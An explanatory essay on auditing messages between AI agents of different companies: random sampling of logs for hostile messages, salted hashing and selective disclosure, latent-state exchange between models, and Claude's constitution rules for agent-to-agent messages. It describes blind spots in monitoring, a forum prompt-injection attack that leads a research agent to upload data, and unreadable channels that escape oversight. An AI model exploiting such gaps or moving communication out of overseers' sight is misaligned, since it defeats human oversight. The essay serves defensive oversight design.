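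A random sample can show how common a problem is, which makes it a good way to check an automated reader's work, but it is likely to miss a rare attack. If 70 of the 70,000 messages were hostile, a sample of 3,000, which a person could read in 25 hours, would contain at least one of them about 95% of the time. If only one message were hostile, the sample would include it about 4% of the time.

Automated readers also need access to the right messages. An activity display or log that covered only approved channels would have missed an unapproved board. Limiting which addresses agents can contact leaves fewer places where such a channel could appear.

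### Trade secrets, personal data and selective disclosure

A2A's opaque execution lets a company hide how its agent works, but it does not require anyone to hide the messages that pass between companies. Companies still have reasons to hide them. For example, the routing agent's messages to the traffic agent could reveal which suppliers the mapping company uses and what it pays them. An agent may also repeat parts of its developer's instructions when it delegates a task.

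Logs also hold personal data. If all three companies keep full copies of the traveller's messages, someone could steal Thursday's appointments from three more places. Keeping logs longer helps investigators but increases that risk.

An operator can delete old data and still keep a log that never changes, if the log contains only a hash of each message and the text is stored elsewhere. Short messages need extra protection, because an attacker could hash likely phrases, such as "dentist at 10:00", until one matched. Adding a long random value, called a salt, to the text before hashing prevents this, as long as the operator deletes the salt along with the text.

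Selective disclosure applies the same idea to individual fields. The signer computes a salted hash for each field and signs the list of hashes:

```
dᵢ = SHA-256(saltᵢ ‖ nameᵢ ‖ valueᵢ)
```

To reveal one field, a company sends the field's name, value and salt with the signed list. The recipient recomputes the hash and looks for it in the list. In the parking dispute, the planning company could reveal the $60 limit in its order without showing the traveller's name or travel dates. SD-JWT, a selective-disclosure version of the signed tokens that many OAuth systems use, works this way. Sweeney points to a draft that would let one holder pass such a credential to another, as a delegation chain would require.

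This technique proves that the revealed fields are genuine, but the company decides which fields to reveal. Any company, honest or not, can claim that a hidden field contains a trade secret. Hiding a field also gives no protection against prompt injection, because someone has to read a message's text to find an instruction in it.

A workable compromise is to give different people different access. Users could see every message that contains their data or leads to an action in their name, each company's security staff could search that company's logs, and an independent auditor could open hidden fields after an incident. Contracts would have to give the auditor that right in advance, since a company whose agent has caused harm may be reluctant to grant it afterwards.

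### Models that exchange internal states

The strongest technical pressure against readable messages comes from research on replacing them with the long lists of numbers that language models compute as they process text. Normally, a model converts its results back into words, and the next model processes those words from the beginning. If the second model can use the first one's numbers directly, both save time and may lose less information.

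*Cache-to-Cache* (Tianyu Fu and colleagues, 2025) describes a connector trained to translate one model's stored internal state into a form another model can use. It reports accuracy about 3 to 5% higher than when the same models exchanged text, at around twice the speed. *Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems* (Zou, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes teams of agents that share internal states without extra training. Across nine test sets, it reports accuracy up to 14.6% higher than the comparison systems, which included single models and teams that exchanged text. The agents produced 70.8 to 83.7% less text and finished about four times as fast.

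Such messages can still meet three of the five requirements, because software can sign a list of numbers, add its hash to a log and link it to a permission. A display could show the numbers, but nobody could read them. A company might ask the sending model for a written version, but nobody could easily verify that it matched the numbers.

For now, the method suits agents inside one company much better than agents that meet over A2A. It requires access to the models' internal states, which commercial developers generally keep private, and *Cache-to-Cache* needs a trained connector for each pairing of models. But A2A messages can contain files and structured data, so the protocol would not stop two companies that agreed to exchange internal states. A sensible rule would allow these exchanges within a system that one operator controls and require text wherever a task or permission passes to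 another company. Communication between companies would be somewhat slower, but that is where readable evidence matters most.

### Rules for the messages that models write

Even in text, a model may write messages that are hard for people to follow. Anthropic trains its Claude models using *Claude's Constitution*, which sets some general rules. Claude should "basically never" lie to or actively deceive anyone it interacts with, and should bring the same values to its dealings with other AI systems as with people in the same roles. It should be honest and transparent with its principals, and should not help other AIs, including copies of itself, behave unsafely.

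These rules cover honesty and conduct, not how Claude should write to another agent. One version of the constitution promises "more detailed guidance" for systems with several models. A fuller version, which also contains the rule about relayed approvals, says that when Claude reads or writes a message to another agent, it should consider whether its human principals would approve of the message if they fully understood it. A message intended to evade human oversight fails this test, and Claude should neither follow it nor pass it on. Claude should also write clear instructions to other agents and make any approvals behind them easy to verify.

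The approval test is about content, so a message in dense shorthand could pass if its meaning was acceptable. The demand for clarity helps, though an instruction that is clear to another model may not be clear to a person. Delegation identifiers would help meet the request for verifiable approvals, because a recipient can check a token but not a sentence such as "the user has agreed".

The test has limited value against injected instructions because the model that writes the message also applies the test. In Malla and Siby's forum attack, the research agent could have believed that the user would approve of the upload, since the user had asked for fixes found online. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude's behaviour may not always match the constitution, and some of Anthropic's specialised models do not fully fit it.

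The constitution covers only Anthropic's models, but a delegation chain may include models from several developers. A company that wanted every agent in a chain to meet this standard would have to write the standard into its contracts and have someone other than the agents check a sample of logged messages against it.
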